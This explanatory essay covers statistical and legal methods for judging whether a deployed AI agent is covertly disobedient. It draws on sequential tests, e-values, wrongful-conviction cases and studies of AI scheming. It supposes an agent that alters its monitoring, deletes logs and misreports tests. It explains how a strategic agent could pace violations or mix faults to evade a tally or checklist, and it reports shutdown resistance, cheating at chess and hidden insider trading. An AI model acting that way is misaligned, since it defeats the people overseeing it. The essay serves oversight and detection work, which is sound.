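Suppose that each of the agent's four anomalies is five times as likely to come from a disobedient agent as from a sound one. If the prior probability of disobedience is 1 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 99, and each anomaly multiplies them by five, so they reach 625 to 99 after the fourth. The probability of disobedience rises to about 5 per cent after the first anomaly, then 20, 56 and 86 per cent. With a prior of 4 per cent, it reaches about 96 per cent after all four.

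A manager who gave each of the four anomalies a 5 per cent chance of being deliberate, and treated them as unrelated, would calculate only a 19 per cent chance that at least one was deliberate. This calculation makes the same error as the crude one about the teacher, because it ignores the possibility that one disposition caused all four.

The result depends heavily on the assumed ratio, because the calculation raises it to the fourth power.

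| Likelihood ratio of each anomaly | Probability of disobedience from a 1% prior | From a 4% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 40% |
| 3 | 45% | 77% |
| 5 | 86% | 96% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.8% |

From the 1 per cent prior, a ratio of about 3.2 for each sign makes disobedience as likely as not, and a ratio of about 6.6 makes it 95 per cent likely. Few people could say with confidence whether a missing log is three times or six times as likely from a disobedient agent. The company should therefore treat the 86 per cent as an illustration and check whether its decision would change if the ratio were 3.

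The anomalies can have different ratios. The false test report may be almost useless as evidence, since sound agents make such mistakes too. If its ratio is 1 and the others stay at 5, the probability from a 1 per cent prior is 56 per cent. The altered monitoring setting might deserve much more weight, because few innocent tasks require an agent to change the software that monitors it. With ratios of 2 for the log, 3 for the folder, 1 for the report and 20 for the monitoring change, the product is 120 and the probability is about 55 per cent. The monitoring change contributes most to this result, so the company would learn most by finding out why the agent made it.

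### Keeping a tally

The company receives its evidence over time. It could recalculate after each event, but it also needs a rule for when to stop watching and act. The statistician Abraham Wald published such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), when factories wanted to check the quality of goods without inspecting more items than necessary. His paper *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes the general idea. The investigator chooses an acceptable risk for each kind of wrong decision, then collects cases until the total evidence is strong enough to decide.

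The test keeps a running product of likelihood ratios, which starts at 1. If this tally reaches an upper boundary, the investigator concludes that the agent is disobedient. If it falls to a lower boundary, the investigator concludes that it is sound. Between the two, the investigator keeps watching. For a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the boundaries are approximately:

upper boundary = (1 − β) ÷ α  
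lower boundary = β ÷ (1 − α)

With 1 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent misses, the upper boundary is .90/.01, or 90, and the lower is .10/.99, or about 0.1.

The upper boundary is 90 because any series of events that takes the tally that high is at least 90 times as probable from a disobedient agent as from a sound one. If the test misses 10 per cent of disobedient agents and flags the other 90 per cent, it can flag sound agents at most one-ninetieth as often, which is 1 per cent of the time. The same argument in reverse gives the lower boundary.

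When observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average than Wald's. In *AgentAssay*, a technical report on testing AI agents, Bhardwaj (2026) considers an agent that should pass 90 per cent of its tests but may have dropped to 80 per cent. Bhardwaj calculates that a test of fixed size with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent would take about 109 runs. Wald's test would take an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 looks like a mistake, since the report's own formula gives more than 50, but the test would still save about half of the runs.

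As with the smoke alarm, most of a test's alarms can be false even when its false alarm rate is low. If 1 per cent of agents are disobedient, fewer than half of the agents this test flags will be disobedient. The tally measures only the new evidence, so the company still has to combine it with the prior.

### Checking at any moment

Wald's error rates assume that the investigator stops only at a boundary. Companies stop for other reasons, such as a quarterly review or a complaint from a customer. They also tend to look again whenever something happens, which makes conventional tests unreliable. If staff ran 18 monthly tests, each independent of the others and with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, a sound agent would have a 17 per cent chance of failing at least one.

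E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested, here that the agent is sound, is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets against the agent's soundness, at odds that would be fair if the agent were sound. If the agent is sound, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, whatever the bets and whenever the betting stops. If more than 1 in 100 such gamblers reached 100 dollars and stopped there, their average would exceed 1 dollar, which is impossible. So the probability that a sound agent's e-value ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. In general, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

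This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's 1939 work. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the underlying theorem allows stopping at any time, mainly because the tally cannot go below zero. *Safe Testing* (2019) likewise shows that the limit on false alarms still holds when people decide as they go whether to continue.

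*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that over a finite period the actual false alarm rate tends to be lower than the threshold suggests, which makes the test somewhat cautious. One reason is that the tally can overshoot the threshold, for example by jumping from 25 to 125 when the threshold is 100. The inequality also doesn't limit the rate of misses, so the company can't declare the agent sound on the basis of a low e-value, as it could if the tally reached the lower boundary in Wald's test.

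A running product of likelihood ratios can serve as the e-value, so the company can use one tally for both methods. If each anomaly has a likelihood ratio of 5, the tally starts at 1 and rises to 5, 25 and then 125. The third anomaly takes it past both Wald's boundary of 90 and the e-value threshold of 100.

### Counting the clean weeks

That tally leaves out the weeks in which nothing odd happened. It can only rise, so it will cross 100 for every sound agent that has occasional anomalies and runs for long enough. The 1 per cent limit on false alarms does not apply to it.

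To include the clean weeks, the company needs the actual anomaly rates, as in the formula for quiet periods. Suppose a sound agent has an anomaly in 0.5 per cent of weeks and a disobedient agent has one in 2.5 per cent. A week with an anomaly multiplies the tally by 5, and a clean week multiplies it by .975/.995, or about 0.98. For a sound agent the average multiplier is .005 × 5 + .995 × (.975/.995), which is exactly 1, so Ville's inequality applies.

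The tally falls from 1 to about 0.2 over the agent's 78 clean weeks. If the four anomalies then occur in four different weeks of a six-week period, the third raises it to about 25 and the fourth to more than 120. The clean weeks therefore delay the alarm from the third anomaly to the fourth.

To turn this tally into a probability, the company must start from the 5 per cent suspicion it held before the record began. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 123, the tally at the end of the six weeks, gives a probability of about 87 per cent. This is almost the same as the earlier 86 per cent, because at these rates 78 clean weeks reduce a 5 per cent suspicion to about 1 per cent. Starting from 1 per cent and also counting the clean weeks would count the record twice.

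If both rates double to 1 and 5 per cent of weeks, the ratio is still 5, but each clean week lowers the tally more. After the fourth anomaly the tally is about 23, which crosses neither threshold, and the probability is about 55 per cent. Wald's test would have reached its lower boundary after 56 clean weeks, months before the first anomaly, and ended with the conclusion that the agent was sound.

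That verdict would be dangerous if the agent has since changed. As Schauer and Zeckhauser state, the formula assumes that a guilty person was guilty throughout. A new model version or an accumulation of stored notes could make a sound agent unsound, and the clean weeks before the change would then delay its discovery. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum chart, in which the tally never falls below its starting point. At the original rates, the agent's tally would still be 1 when the first anomaly arrived, and the third anomaly would take it past 100. But Ville's inequality no longer applies to the tally, and a sound agent will eventually set off the alarm. Users therefore choose a threshold according to how often they can tolerate a false alarm.

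### A trial with AI agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to AI agents to detect, while an agent is still working on a task, that it will end with a wrong answer. Developers already use verifiers for this, models that score each step an agent takes. The scores can be informative, but a developer who stops every run with a low score does not know how many runs that would have succeeded will be stopped too.

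Accurate scores can still lead to many false alarms, as an example from the paper shows. Out of 100,000 runs, a verifier gives 99,000 a 0.5 per cent chance of success and 1,000 a 50 per cent chance. Both figures are correct, so 495 runs in the large group and 500 in the small one would succeed. A developer who stops every run whose chance of success is 1 per cent or less will stop 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false alarm rate of about 50 per cent.

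E-valuator starts with finished runs whose outcomes are known. It uses half of them to estimate how much more probable a given series of scores is in failing runs than in successful ones. This ratio is the tally. From the other half, it takes the highest value the tally reached in each successful run and sets a threshold that few successful runs would exceed, with a margin for sampling error. In a new run, it updates the tally after every step and raises an alarm if the tally passes the threshold.

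Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on six collections of mathematics problems and general questions. They used Aviary and OctoTools, two agents that call outside tools, and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six collections. The table gives their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with the false alarm limit set at 40 per cent.

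| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
| E-value threshold with estimated ratios | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier scores with a threshold learned from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Stopping runs early also saves computation. On the MATH problems, E-valuator reduced the text the model generated by 16 per cent, but accuracy fell from 57 to 49 per cent.

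The e-value threshold needs no past runs if the likelihood ratios are exactly right. Here the researchers had to estimate the ratios, and a variant of the threshold exceeded its limit on four of the six collections. The violation on HotpotQA was tiny, but it matters for the company, which did not even estimate its ratio of 5 from data, so its threshold of 100 does not guarantee a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

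E-valuator avoids this by learning its threshold from successful runs, and a few hundred labelled runs were enough in the experiments. Stricter limits require more, and with the paper's settings a 1 per cent limit takes at least 765 successful runs just to set the threshold. The company has plenty of finished tasks, but E-valuator tests whether a single run will produce a correct answer. To test dispositions in the same way, the company would need records of many agents it knows to be sound. Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting harmful runs only as a possible future use.

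### What these methods assume about the agent

The limit on false alarms depends on knowing how sound agents behave. Suppose the company believes that sound agents have anomalies in 0.5 per cent of weeks, but the true figure is 2 per cent because the work is messy. A sound agent's score on the original tally would then drift upwards and eventually cross 100. The company can protect itself by using the highest rate it considers plausible for sound agents, but this weakens the evidence. If that rate is 2 per cent and the rate for disobedient agents stays at 2.5 per cent, each anomaly has a ratio of only 1.25. Four anomalies would then raise a 1 per cent suspicion to about 2.4 per cent.

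The rate of misses depends on how disobedient agents behave, which is harder to learn. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that one can swap the two hypotheses to limit misses instead of false alarms. This requires examples of the bad behaviour drawn from the same source as future cases. Nobody has a collection of covertly disobedient agents to draw on, and a strategic agent may not resemble those already caught.

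Such an agent could also exploit the tally. At the original rates, about 79 clean weeks cancel one anomaly, so an agent that knew this could commit one violation every year and a half and keep its tally level indefinitely. It might do better by misbehaving only in ways that don't change the observations, so that every likelihood ratio is 1. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) shows a similar blind spot in fraud-detection software. In a test on about 590,000 transactions, the monitoring detected every artificial change that altered the transactions' visible features. It missed changes to which transactions were fraudulent when those features stayed the same.

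Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a related weakness in rules for companies that sell AI services. They prove that a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can keep out every provider that breaks the rules, without losing any that obeys them, only if every random mixture of forbidden behaviours is also forbidden. Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose the company tolerates missing logs in up to 2 per cent of tasks and wrong folders in up to 2 per cent. An agent that loses logs in 3 per cent of tasks breaks the rule, as does one that opens wrong folders in 3 per cent. But an agent that chooses between the two patterns at random for each task, with equal probability, will do each in 1.5 per cent of tasks and pass.

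A single limit of 2 per cent on the two faults combined would catch this agent. It would also catch a sound agent that the old rule allowed, one that happens to have each fault in 1.5 per cent of tasks, because the two agents have the same counts.

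## What goes wrong when weak signs are added up, or kept apart?

The 86 per cent probability of disobedience is too high if the agent's four anomalies share an innocent cause, or if staff chose them because they looked suspicious. The opposite mistake is to explain away each anomaly separately without asking whether one cause produced them all.

### Signs that share a cause

Suppose a storage fault on the company's servers during the six weeks deleted a log file and the agent's notes on which tests it had run. Without the notes, the agent reported a test it had only planned. Among agents with a missing log, sound ones may then make false reports as often as disobedient ones. If so, once staff know about the missing log, the false report adds almost no evidence of disobedience, and its likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.

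The probability of disobedience is then 56 per cent instead of 86, the same result as in the earlier calculation that treated the false report as worthless. The other two anomalies might also share a cause, such as a badly worded request to tidy up the alerts that led the agent both to the wrong folder and to the monitoring setting. Only two independent signs would then remain, and the probability would be about 20 per cent. Often, signs are only partly dependent. If the storage fault accounts for only some false reports, the report might keep a ratio of 2, which gives 72 per cent.

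Four anomalies in six weeks, after 18 quiet months, suggest something changed. The company can't tell from the timing alone whether the change was in the agent's disposition or in its surroundings. A server migration or a new manager who writes vague instructions could also produce a cluster.

Dependence between signs can also strengthen the case against the agent. Suppose the missing log covers the job in which the agent opened the forbidden folder. A disobedient agent would have a reason to delete that log, whereas a random clean-up would be far more likely to delete one of the thousands of others. Staff would still have to rule out a crash during the job that both sent the agent to the wrong folder and destroyed the log.

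### Coincidences in a large population

Independent events sometimes cluster by chance. Suppose a sound agent produces an innocent event that looks like one of these anomalies once in 100,000 tasks, or about once every nine months. It completes about 15,400 tasks in six weeks, so it should produce 0.15 such events on average in that time. The chance of four or more in a given six weeks is about 1 in 50,000, using the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events.

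Sound agents will sometimes produce a cluster this rare if enough companies run them, so a manager who hears that figure shouldn't conclude that the agent is almost certainly unsound. If 10,000 companies ran sound agents like this one for 18 months, each would have 13 six-week periods, which makes 130,000 in all, and two or three companies would see four lookalikes in one period. If the six weeks can start on any day, as they can when people notice a cluster first and then choose its boundaries, the expected number of companies rises to about 11. People would hear from those companies but not from the thousands with nothing to report.

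To judge what a cluster means, we also need to know how many disobedient agents would have one. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 agents are disobedient and produce such events five times as often as sound agents do. About 10 of them would have a cluster in one of the fixed periods, compared with two or three of the sound agents, so most clusters would come from disobedient agents. If only 10 agents were disobedient, about one of them would have a cluster, and most clusters would come from sound agents.

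*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) mentions a California couple who won two lotteries on the same day. One estimate put the chance at 1 in 26 trillion, yet nobody took the win as proof of fraud, because people understand that millions play the lottery. An investigation looks at only one nurse or software agent, so people forget how many others there are.

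### Searching harder

People search more closely once they are suspicious. After the first anomaly, staff may stop sampling the agent's work and read all of it, and they will then find innocent anomalies of a kind that had gone unnoticed for 18 months. If the closer search finds ten times as many, the chance of finding four or more in six weeks rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 14, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Widening the definition of an anomaly has the same effect.

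Suspicion can also affect how people classify what they find. Suppose reviewers who know that the agent is under suspicion mislabel innocent events as anomalies twice as often as they otherwise would. Each anomaly then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 instead of 5, and four of them raise a 1 per cent suspicion to 28 per cent.

### The case of Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a Dutch nurse at hospitals in The Hague. Courts convicted her in three successive decisions between 2003 and 2006, ultimately of seven murders and three attempted murders. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) points out that nobody had ever seen her commit any of these crimes.

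Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who reported to the court, compared the duty rosters of three wards with a list of "incidents", meaning deaths and medical emergencies. On one ward, all eight incidents had occurred during the accused nurse's shifts. Elffers calculated that an innocent nurse had less than a 1 in 342 million chance of experiencing as many incidents as she had. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, set out the assumptions behind this figure, including that every nurse is equally likely to experience an incident in a shift.

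*Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) also describes a mathematical mistake in the figure. For each ward, Elffers calculated a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. He then multiplied the three p-values and treated the product as another p-value. This makes ordinary results look remarkable. Ten wards with a p-value of one half each would give a product of about 1 in 1,000. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent p-values, gives roughly 1 in 1.6 million instead of 1 in 342 million.

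The assumption that all innocent nurses face the same risk mattered far more. Some nurses work more nights than others, or look after sicker patients. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, used the same data but allowed for innocent differences between nurses, and obtained a probability of about 1 in 49. Among 100 innocent nurses who worked as much as de Berk did, about two would have as many incidents.

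Even the figure of 1 in 49 was calculated on the assumption that the list of incidents was sound. Several medical experts had classified incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because de Berk was present. If her presence helped to put an incident on the list, the list can't be used as evidence that she was present suspiciously often.

The court of appeal claimed to have dropped the statistical calculations, but Richard Gill and colleagues argue that its verdict still relied on an intuition that so many incidents were very improbable. The prosecution's case collapsed after experts discredited the toxicological evidence in the death that had triggered the investigation, and a court acquitted de Berk in 2010. Two of the 2008 paper's four authors had been expert witnesses for the defence, and Gill co-wrote several of the analyses. These critics of the case against her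 were therefore not neutral, but the error in multiplying the p-values is plain regardless of who points it out.

### Advice for investigators

The Royal Statistical Society commissioned the report by Green and colleagues because it was concerned about cases of this kind. They observe that in an ordinary murder case, somebody clearly killed the victim, and investigators have to find out who. When a cluster of deaths raises suspicion, investigators must also establish whether there was a murder at all. (The company has this problem with its missing log.) In Leiden University's *In a normal murder case, you actually have a body* (2023), Gill warns that investigators who have only a cluster may assume that a murderer is at work and look selectively for evidence that fits.

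Jane Bolding, a nurse in Maryland, was the primary nurse on duty during 57 cardiac arrests, while no colleague had more than five in comparable periods. A government epidemiologist put the chance of this at about 1 in 100 trillion. A judge acquitted her in 1988 because the statistics placed her at the scene but did not connect her with a criminal act. Green and colleagues stress that such figures can't exclude other causes, including unmeasured ones. They add that murder by a healthcare professional is extremely rare, with perhaps a dozen or so proven cases a year among many millions of staff worldwide.

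They advise investigators to consider every possible cause of the deaths and to look for evidence against their theory as well as for it. They particularly recommend blinding, which means temporarily withholding facts that could bias someone's judgement. For example, a doctor can decide whether a death was suspicious before learning which nurse was on duty. The Society also called on everyone involved in such cases to consult professional statisticians in its announcement, *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases*.

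### Claims that AI models are scheming

Researchers who look for deception in AI models can also be too ready to count whatever looks suspicious as evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines studies of "scheming", which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

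A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers noted such combinations without asking how often striking ones would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest quoted string was 16 signs asking for an orange, and Terrace found that the researchers were unconsciously prompting Nim.

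Summerfield and colleagues argue that evidence of scheming is often anecdotal. In one much-repeated story, the language model GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out computers. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

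They also find that many studies lack a suitable comparison. In one study of chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which they accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

In other studies, researchers tell a model to complete its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and report that it sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory information about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers between desserts just as often, the original result may reflect conflicting instructions rather than an aversion to being shut down. They add that researchers in the field have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming and too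 readily describe models as "pretending" or "willing".

One reply is that a single example can be informative. A study in which a model traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager presented the result as an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often such behaviour would occur. This is a fair defence of that study. Showing that a model can deceive may be reason enough to watch it more closely, but it does not provide a likelihood ratio. Contrived scenarios are also defensible, because without them people might learn that a model can blackmail someone only after it has done so in real use.

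Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models, and they acknowledge that some researchers already use control conditions. Their criticism concerns studies published by mid-2025 and may not apply to later ones. It applies only in part to the company's agent. The agent's four anomalies occurred during ordinary work, so an artificial scenario cannot explain them, but the company still needs to know how often trustworthy agents do such things.

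Summerfield and colleagues also recall a principle of parsimony, under which one should not attribute behaviour to complex mental processes when a simpler explanation is available. The principle needs care when there are several events, because four simple explanations that are each plausible alone may together be less plausible than one explanation that covers all the events.

### The Therac-25 accidents

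The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed a far stronger beam, which had to strike a metal target before it reached the patient. Earlier models had independent hardware that prevented the strong beam from firing without the target in place, but the Therac-25 relied on software to do this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it assumed that extensive testing had reduced them.

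In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, complained that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have delivered the wrong kind of beam, and AECL replied that this was impossible. In July the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly stopped during a treatment and displayed that it had given no dose. The operator resumed each time because such interruptions were common, and the patient received a severe overdose. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch. It changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

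In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her skin after treatment. AECL told the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused them, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. A hospital in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its machine over two years. In March 1986 a patient there felt a violent shock during treatment, and the machine displayed "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers could not reproduce the message and suggested an electrical problem. They also told the hospital's physicist that they knew of no overdoses, although AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident months earlier.

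Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient in Tyler. This time the physicist and the operator experimented until they could reproduce the message. They found that the machine could deliver an overdose if the operator corrected a typing mistake very quickly.

AECL's explanations were possible, but it never confirmed them. It changed the switch without establishing that the switch had failed, then treated the improvement as a reason to dismiss later complaints. The accidents did not all come from the same programming error, since a different one caused the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. They shared a design that allowed software errors to injure patients, which an investigator who combined only identical faults would have missed.

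Hindsight makes this pattern look more obvious than it was at the time, since historians mostly study scattered complaints that turned out to have a common cause. Even so, AECL could have told each hospital about the earlier injuries without first proving that they were connected.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

In the British Post Office scandal, people took the blame for a trusted program's errors. Post Office branches used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster, who ran the branch, of theft or false accounting. Many subpostmasters later testified that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having such problems.

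Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on the basis of Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years there had been only 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon first came into use. The annual number rose from about 8 to more than 50. This rise was reason enough to examine the software, because a faulty system would have produced it. It did not prove a fault, because a good accounting system might also have exposed thieves who had previously escaped.

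Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required English prosecutors who relied on a computer's output to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since then, courts have followed the common-law presumption that a computer worked properly unless there is evidence that it did not, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

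The Post Office relied on this presumption in its prosecutions, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, an article on the blog Bentham's Gaze. A defendant had to produce evidence of faults in a system that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Courts also began each trial assuming that Horizon worked, no matter how many subpostmasters had already disputed its figures. In December 2019, a High Court judge in a civil case brought by a group of subpostmasters finally concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

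The presumption was only partly to blame. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability and had not disclosed what it knew about the problems. If it had done both, defendants would have had the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption.

The presumption was still in force in mid-2026. In February, the law reform charity JUSTICE had briefed Parliament on an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). When the House of Lords debated the bill on 10 March, peers expected the government to change the rules of court procedure instead. One peer complained that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error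 could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the error.

On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules on computer output, which ministers were to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Computers produce so much ordinary evidence that such a rule could delay many trials in which nobody doubts the computers. The minutes of the committee's next meeting, on 12 June, do not mention the subject.

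The company risks making a similar presumption about its monitoring software. If that software supplies the evidence about both the missing log and the altered setting, a fault in it could explain two of the four anomalies. Records can be lost without anyone removing them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to a bug in the English court service's systems that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

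### Precautions against both mistakes

The company should define an anomaly before it starts counting. If it writes the definition only after the four events, it will probably tailor the definition to fit them, as the experts did when they let de Berk's presence determine what was suspicious. A late definition is still useful for judging later events. The company can also apply it to older records, provided staff search them as thoroughly as they searched the last six weeks.

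In that search, staff should count the clean cases, such as jobs with complete logs, folders the agent properly left alone and tests it reported correctly, and make the same count for other agents. If six ordinary weeks from the previous year contain three similar events, most of the apparent change disappears. The company could also mix the four anomalies with 36 odd events from other agents and earlier months, and ask reviewers to rate all 40 without knowing which agent is under suspicion. If they rate the four no worse than the rest, the anomalies deserve little weight.

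The comparison agents should run on different models. Copies of the same model may share a bad disposition, so if another copy also opens forbidden folders, that does not show that sound agents do this.

Staff can look for a common cause by checking what changed shortly before the first anomaly and whether other programs on the same servers lost files. They should also test each innocent explanation. The likelihood ratio for a missing log already allows for the possibility that a clean-up program deleted it, so the company needs new evidence to lower the ratio further, such as records showing that the program ran that night and deleted similar files.

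Somebody must also be able to see all the reports together. If the four anomalies reached four different employees, each would put the probability of disobedience at about 5 per cent and might reasonably close the matter. Someone who knew of all four would put it at 86 per cent, or at 56 or 20 per cent if some of the anomalies shared a cause.

The same applies across companies, but AI agents differ from nurses in that many companies can use the same model. Suppose all 10,000 do. If the model is sound, two or three companies should see four lookalikes in one of the fixed six-week periods. If it is disposed to disobey and produces such events five times as often, about 1,000 companies should see four. A single company with a cluster can't tell whether the model is sound, but a developer that receives every company's reports easily can. The companies would have to use the same definition of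 an event and search equally hard, or those that searched hardest would appear to have the worst agents.

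## How do courts treat proof built from many inconclusive facts?

Prosecutors often have to prove that someone committed a crime nobody saw, so they rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury could infer the crime. A witness who saw rain gives direct evidence of it, while one who saw a visitor arrive with a dripping umbrella gives circumstantial evidence. Judges have argued since the nineteenth century about how to combine such facts, and some of their rules would help anyone who has to judge a series of anomalies.

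### The rope and the chain

In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), the English judge Chief Baron Pollock told the jury that several facts that each raise only a suspicion may together justify a conviction. He compared circumstantial evidence to a rope made of several cords, where three cords together can hold a weight that one might not. He rejected the popular comparison to a chain, with each fact as a link, because a chain falls if one link breaks.

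Some arguments really are chains, however, and Australian judges disagreed for years about which rule to apply. Hamer, in *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction*, traces the dispute. Lindy Chamberlain stood trial for murdering her two-month-old baby. The prosecution alleged that she had cut the baby's throat in the family car, and relied partly on tests that had found traces of a baby's blood there. Her lawyers cast doubt on the tests. In 1984 the leading judgment in the High Court of Australia accepted that a jury may infer guilt from a combination of facts, none of which would be enough alone. But it added that jurors may use a fact in this way only if they are sure of that fact beyond reasonable doubt. A majority held that the jury should not have relied on the blood. (Chamberlain lost this appeal, but another court quashed her conviction in 1988.)

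Justice Deane disagreed with the rule. If guilt depends on each of four matters, he wrote, the prosecution must obviously prove all four beyond reasonable doubt. But if any one of two hundred matters would establish guilt, and each is more likely true than false, he thought it absurd to make the jury disregard all two hundred because it was not sure of any particular one.

The High Court moved towards his view in 1990. A man called Shepherd had appealed against his conviction for conspiring to import heroin. Two undercover police officers said they had heard him taking instructions, several accomplices implicated him, and the prosecution pointed to payments that looked like proceeds. Justice Dawson held that the jury could consider all this evidence together without being sure of each part, and that only an "indispensable" link in the reasoning needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

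Dawson presented his ruling in *Shepherd* as consistent with the 1984 *Chamberlain* judgment. Hamer argues convincingly that it was not, because the *Chamberlain* judges compared the evidence to a rope, whose cords are strong together, but still applied the strict standard to each fact. Hamer also found later decisions that cited *Shepherd* but followed the older rule.

Each rule is still right for one kind of argument. Justice Roden, at an earlier stage of the Shepherd litigation, imagined three facts, each 90 per cent likely. If guilt requires all three, its probability is .9 × .9 × .9, or about 73 per cent, and a fourth such fact would reduce it to 66 per cent. If any one of the three would establish guilt, the probability is 1 − .1³, or 99.9 per cent. Both calculations assume the facts are independent.

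To prove that the agent destroyed evidence, the company would have to prove a chain of three steps: that a log of the job existed, that the agent deleted it, and that it did so to hide what it had done. If staff are 90 per cent sure of each step, given the steps before it, they should be only 73 per cent sure of the accusation. To be 95 per cent sure of the accusation, they would have to be about 98.3 per cent sure of each step. The problem is greater under a lower standard of proof. If each step is 70 per cent likely, each satisfies the balance of probabilities, but the chance that all three are true is only 34 per cent. Hamer notes that each step in a civil case would therefore have to meet a higher standard, which depends on the length of the chain.

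The evidence that the agent is covertly disobedient is more like Pollock's rope. It differs slightly from Roden's second example, because no single anomaly would prove disobedience even if staff were certain that anomaly had occurred. Hamer models such a case by multiplying likelihood ratios, the same method that raised the estimated probability of the agent's disobedience from 1 to 86 per cent.

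When facts combine like strands in a rope, even one that only probably happened can strengthen the proof. Suppose that disobedient agents open a forbidden folder in 10 per cent of months and sound agents in 2 per cent. The company's monitoring software reports a visit in 90 per cent of the months that have one and, mistakenly, in 1 per cent of the months that do not. A report is then about 3.6 times as likely from a disobedient agent as from a sound one. If the agent initially had a 1 per cent chance of being disobedient, a report raises that to about 3.5 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if the visit were certain. The chance that the reported visit really happened is only about two in three, so a rule that excluded every fact open to reasonable doubt would discard this evidence.

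Most real cases combine both structures. In *Van Beelen*, the 1973 murder case from which the *Chamberlain* judges took their rule, the prosecution relied on a chain. It had to show that police had found trace materials on the victim and in connection with the accused, that the traces matched, that the match meant contact, and that contact meant guilt. But several pairs of matching traces supported the link between the match and contact, and separate evidence showed that the accused had the opportunity to commit the crime. Hamer concludes that a link needs proof beyond reasonable doubt only if no independent evidence supports the same conclusion or one further along. If the company learns that a clean-up script deleted the log, the accusation of destroying evidence fails, but three of the four facts supporting the suspicion of disobedience remain.

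### When guilt must be the only reasonable explanation

Combining facts is risky because people who suspect an answer tend to make the facts fit it. Baron Alderson, another English judge, warned a jury in *Hodge's Case* (1838) that the mind may "take a pleasure in adapting circumstances to one another". He told the jurors to convict only if the facts allowed no rational conclusion other than guilt.

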